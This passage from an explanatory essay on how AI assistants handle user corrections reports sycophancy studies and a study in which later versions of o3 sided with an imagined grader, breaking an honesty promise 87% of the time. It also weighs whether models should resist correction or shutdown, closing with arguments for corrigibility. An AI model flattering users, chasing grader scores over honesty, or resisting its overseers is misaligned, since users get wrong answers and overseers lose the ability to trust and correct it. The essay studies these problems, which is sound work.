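People only slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user, and often when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters in the Chatbot Arena dataset favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while participants in the Community Alignment dataset leaned against it by two. So the bias depends on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating.

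These results weaken the claim that people simply teach models to flatter them. But the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, excluding ties, and even a slight preference for agreement can matter if training amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. People who click a thumbs-up in ChatGPT may differ from all three groups.

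Training can also produce sycophancy without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Adding a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, averaging about seven points across 14 finished models.

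Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models without using ratings or judges. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates rose by 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better. Developers who remove thumbs-up ratings from training would therefore still have to watch for sycophancy, because training a model to sound friendly can also cause it.

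### Siding with the grader

A model that learns from scores may come to pursue the scores themselves, as four of the dog programs did. Developers can't easily detect this, because whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model follows a grader's preferences or users' preferences. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that an automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Neither style was better, so if both copies adopt the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

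They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions the public used. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

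In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
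| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early one's on what it thought the grader wanted. When it believed that honesty would score well, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it hadn't simply become more dishonest.

The documents described an automated code grader, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Favoring the grader also doesn't explain the sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues found when only correctness counted, because a model optimizing for its grader's score would have ignored the user. But if users' ratings supply part of the score, a model like the late version of o3 could treat "No, grams" mainly as evidence of what gets a thumbs-up.

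## Can a system work out which kind of correction it has received, or should it ask?

An assistant can use the conversation to judge how likely it is that a correction is deliberate teaching rather than incidental evidence, instead of assuming the same answer for every correction. It also has to judge how much the user knows and how broadly the user means the correction to apply. Evidence about one of these questions usually helps answer the others.

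### Several unknowns at once

In the leaflet example, passages like the one naming the bridge's engineer are wrong 30% of the time. A careful reviewer misses one error in ten, and a casual reader misses eight in ten. If the user is equally likely to be either, they will leave an average of 835 out of 1,000 such passages uncorrected, and 135 of those will be wrong. An uncorrected passage therefore has a 16% chance of being wrong. The user's silence on one such passage also lowers the chance that they were reviewing from 50% to 44%, because reviewers speak up more often.

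If the user adds "I've been through the whole page", and reviewers are ten times as likely as casual readers to say so, the chance of an error falls to about 7%. But if only half of reviewers know the subject well enough to notice if the page names the wrong engineer, the chance is 19% even if the user is certainly reviewing.

Bayes' rule can handle all of these unknowns together:

P(w, i, k, s | c) ∝ P(c | w, i, k, s) P(w, i, k, s)

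Here w is what the user wants or what is true, i is whether the user intends to teach, k is what the user knows, s is the scope they have in mind, and c is everything they said and left unsaid. To find the probability of one scope, the assistant adds up the results over all combinations of w, i and k.

The baker's correction shows why it helps to estimate them together. Suppose 40% of people who correct a recipe are trying to teach. Three-quarters of them mean every recipe, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Half of them give a reason, compared with a tenth of everyone else. (These figures are invented, and those for the oven are the same as before.) The baker knows which units they want, so k drops out. If the baker doesn't mention the oven, the assistant should conclude:

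| What the baker says | Is trying to teach | Means every recipe | Is happy with Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, grams." | 18% | 34% | 62% |
| "No, grams, my cups are never level." | 67% | 59% | 79% |

The second remark changes the assistant's conclusions about future recipes and the oven, though it mentions neither. The table reflects only the fact that the baker gave a reason. The content of that reason should widen the correction's scope further, since cups that are never level will spoil next week's cake too.

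### What a chat has in place of eye contact

A chat assistant can't see where the user is looking, but it can use the wording of the correction and the surrounding conversation as cues. Researchers have tested some of these cues on language models.

| Cue | What it suggests | Evidence from language models and similar programs |
|---|---|---|
| "From now on" or "only for this one" | The scope | Stephan and colleagues' model applied feedback beyond the situations it was for |
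| A general description instead of a specific instruction | A wider scope | Sumers and colleagues' program chose better when it estimated scope from the advice |
| Accepting a proposal instead of ignoring it | A standing agreement | *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that models often missed the difference |
| A stated reason | Teaching, and where the rule stops applying | Apparently untested |
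| "I've read it all" | Silence about the rest means something | Apparently untested |
| An edit made in passing, alongside a new request | Fixing, without much thought of teaching | Apparently untested |

The cues can mislead. Someone who types "you always use cups" is complaining about past answers, and "always" doesn't make the complaint a standing rule. A reason can also limit a correction to the user's current situation, as in "grams, I've lost my measuring cup".

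Milli and Dragan's robot got no better at working out the rules of the tile game when it allowed for people being partly literal and partly pedagogic. That is a reason to doubt that a system can work out which kind of correction it has received. But the robot had only steps on a grid as evidence, and a chat user can signal deliberate teaching with words such as "from now on".

That is a reason to expect an assistant to do better at inferring scope. It is a weaker reason to expect the assistant to infer teaching, because it can be right that somebody is teaching and wrong about how they do it. A developer could check the assistant's guesses by asking a sample of users what they meant.

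### The price of a question

The assistant can also ask the baker, "Should I use grams in future recipes too?" That settles the scope but costs the baker some time and patience. Let p be the chance that the baker means every recipe, m the cost of missing a real rule, v the cost of inventing one, and q the cost of the question. If the answer is reliable, the question is worth asking when

q < min(p × m, (1 − p) × v)

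The right-hand side is the expected annoyance from the assistant's best guess. In the earlier example, missing a rule made the baker repeat one remark, while inventing a rule spoiled three recipes, each as annoying as repeating a remark. With those figures, the best guess causes, on average, at most 0.75 times the annoyance of repeating a remark. If answering a question is as annoying as repeating a remark, the assistant should therefore never ask.

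The result changes if the baker will make ten more recipes and would have to repeat the correction each time. Then m is 10, and a question that is as much trouble as one correction is worth asking whenever p is between 10% and 67%.

| Chance that the baker means every recipe | Average cost of the best guess | Better to ask than guess? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | No |
| 34% ("No, grams.") | 2.0 | Yes |
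| 59% (with a reason) | 1.2 | Yes, just |
| 95% ("From now on, grams.") | 0.15 | No |

Acting on a guess and telling the user is often less trouble than asking. The assistant can use grams in the next recipe and add a line saying so. If reading the line is 0.1 units of trouble for the baker, and a wrong guess now spoils only one recipe, the average trouble is 0.1 + (1 − p). That is less than the trouble of a question whenever p is above 10%, and below 10% the assistant does best to leave future recipes alone, so it never needs to ask about recipes.

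Asking is better when one wrong step is expensive or hard to undo. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec includes the example, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), of an agent that pays a user's invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details on an invoice have changed. Under the Spec's general rule, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive.

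An assistant can also postpone the question. If only 30% of bakers come back for another recipe, waiting until they return to ask avoids 70% of the questions. In the meantime, the assistant has to store the correction as unresolved, as the coding tool in *TellOnce* does, instead of saving it as a rule or discarding it.

### Teaching models to ask

Language models have tended to ask too little. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models make sure they understand each other. Models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and early misunderstandings in a conversation predicted later breakdowns.

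Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) think models guess instead of asking because of how developers collect preferences. An annotator who compares two replies usually sees only the conversation so far, so a confident guess looks more helpful than a question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, they simulated how the conversation would continue and scored each reply by whether users with different meanings in mind ended up with the answers they wanted. Training on those scores improved the match with users' intended answers by about 5% over standard methods, and made the models about 3% better at judging when a question was needed.

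*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a similar approach, which rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. A well-chosen question can therefore save a user time. But the trained model also changed in other ways, so questions may account for only part of the gain.

AI systems still have difficulty knowing when to ask. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) found that coding agents did much better on vague tasks when they could get the missing details from a simulated user, but struggled to tell vague tasks from clear ones. Models had similar trouble in the 2026 tests with standing arrangements, where they were supposed to ask only if the user had never answered the proposal.

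These experiments mostly concern unclear requests. Users may be less willing to answer a question about the scope of a correction, because they have just had to point out a mistake.

### Doing as told without believing it

An assistant can sometimes act on a correction without deciding what is true, so it doesn't always need to resolve its uncertainty. If a user changes cups to grams in a recipe, it can use grams without concluding that cups are wrong. If a user changes a date in a leaflet from 1932 to 1934, it can print 1934, say once that its sources give 1932, and still answer 1932 when someone else asks.

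This works only if the assistant also keeps instructions and facts apart in its memory. If a user asks for a leaflet to say that a bridge opened in 1934, an accurate note is "This user wants the leaflet to say 1934." If the assistant instead records "The bridge opened in 1934," it may later repeat the date to the user as though it had a source.

The more a correction could affect people outside the conversation, the more the assistant needs to know whether it is true before acting on it. A wrong year for a bridge would do the leaflet's readers little harm, but if the user changes the dose on a leaflet about a medicine, printing the new figure could hurt a patient, who won't see the assistant's note to the user about conflicting sources.

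### Orders as evidence of what somebody wants

An assistant that can tell an order from a fact still has to decide whether to carry out the order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control if its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

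In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One robot always obeys. Another treats each order as evidence of the person's preferences, combines it with all earlier orders, and does whatever it thinks the person would like best.

If the person never makes a mistake, the second robot can't do better than the obedient one. If the person does make mistakes, and the second robot's model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average and can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

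Suppose a baker always wants the same units and types the right ones 80% of the time. Each order for grams multiplies the odds that the baker prefers grams by four, and each order for cups divides them by four. After nine orders for grams and one for cups, the odds are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to one. The robot that infers preferences will treat "cups" as a slip and use grams.

But that conclusion depends on the baker always wanting the same units. Suppose that out of 100 recipes, the baker types "cups" by mistake for two and really wants cups for five, perhaps because those recipes come from a grandmother's notebook. Then five of the seven orders for cups are deliberate, and a robot that overrides all seven is wrong 71% of the time. It will also be very confident, because its model doesn't include the possibility that the baker sometimes wants cups.

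Milli and colleagues found the same danger in simulations. When a robot's model of a person left out something the person cared about, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. The obedient robot can't make this error because it doesn't use such a model.

They also suggest a way for a robot to notice the problem. One method they study picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far. A robot using it should agree with the first order, because the best explanation for a single order is that the person wanted it. If the robot would disobey that early, its model is probably missing something. The robot could therefore obey for a while, check how often it would have disagreed, and take over more decisions only if this reveals no problem with its model. Overall, they recommend leaning towards obedience.

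The system can also ask, as in an example from OpenAI's revised Model Spec. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a user who had asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants it to order a lava cake. OpenAI says the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. It counts both refusing outright and placing the order as if the earlier request didn't exist as violations.

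### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The lava cake example is part of a larger revision that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies approach it differently, with OpenAI setting out rules of action and Anthropic putting more weight on character and virtue.

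Both companies reject word-for-word obedience, but they also worry about models reading too much into a request. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user asks it to fix one bug, Claude should mention other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. By analogy, after "No, grams" an assistant could point out that the oven temperature is in Fahrenheit without changing it.

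OpenAI has also adopted rules for remembered corrections. The model should carry them forward so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and it should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, as 日本時事新聞 reports. According to KIberblick, it shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If users ask how their history affected an answer, the model should tell them fully and accurately.

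These rules favour the literal reading for scope. Under them, "No, grams" changes this recipe, and "from now on, grams" changes the rest. They don't cover a user who has corrected the same thing in three recipes without stating a rule, but who clearly doesn't want to say it a fourth time. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they give little guidance in hard cases. The changed bank details are such an example, since almost any sensible rule would have the agent ask.

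Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, so Claude shouldn't pretend that a user has convinced it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI lets users ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an earlier update, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. By these standards, an assistant that still believes the year is 1932 may print 1934 but shouldn't tell the user "you're right".

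OpenAI also warns models not to turn a request for help into a lecture. An assistant that repeated its doubts about 1934 in every draft would be exhausting to work with, even though it was being honest.

The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the Spec. This caveat matters because, in earlier experiments, models instructed to use a memory only where it applied often used it elsewhere.

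### When a model should accept a correction it disagrees with

Both companies make an exception for one kind of correction. They want a model to cooperate when the people responsible for it decide to change it, pause it or shut it down, even if it disagrees.

OpenAI made this a separate principle in October 2026 and placed it at the highest level of the Spec, which no instruction in a conversation can override. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must remain *corrigible*, meaning open to correction by those people. It must not hide relevant information, obstruct changes or evade monitoring, and the rule also covers human control over future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through legitimate channels. The previous version told models not to aim to escape shutdown but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

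Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first when Claude's aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. This doesn't require Claude to defer to Anthropic about what is true or good. Claude may object, and it may act as a "conscientious objector" by refusing to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not use lies, sabotage or escape to resist being corrected or shut down.

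*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model already has a reason to let people stop it when it is unsure whether an action is good. It may therefore seem odd to separate this deference from the evidence. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to a person. If the model goes ahead, the average value is 1. If it waits for the person, who stops it only when the action is bad, the average is 5, because a stopped action is worth 0.

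This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it estimates that going ahead is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.90. But if the person would also mistakenly stop 1% of good actions, waiting is worth only 9.80, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring the person. A robot with a badly wrong model could be just as confident, which is why OpenAI's rule applies even when the AI is confident that it is right.

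A model's disagreement can itself be a sign that something is wrong with the model. Imagine 1,000 models, 950 of them with sound judgement and 50 with some hidden flaw, and suppose that their overseers try to correct each one once. The sound models object only when the correction is a mistake, which happens 2% of the time. The flawed ones object 60% of the time. That gives 19 objections from sound models and 30 from flawed ones, so 61% of the objections come from flawed models, even though 95% of the models are sound. (These numbers are invented too.)

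If every model resisted whenever it objected, 19 would avoid a mistaken correction and 30 would keep their flaws. Overseers can usually reverse a bad change, especially if the model has told them why it disagrees, but they may not get another chance to correct a model that has learned to evade them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* makes clear a drawback of this argument, which is that a model that never resists gives up whatever good its better judgement could have done. Such a model also leaves people unprotected from careless or malicious overseers. How much this matters depends on how well people can check a model's judgement. Anthropic presents its priority on safety as suited to a period when people can't yet do this reliably, so the case for that priority should weaken as the checks improve.

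The exception covers only people with authority over the model, and only their decisions about how to run or change it. The user who says the bridge opened in 1934 is making a factual claim, which the assistant can weigh like any other evidence. Even if OpenAI decided to retrain a model to answer 1934, the model could first report that its sources give 1932 and still cooperate.
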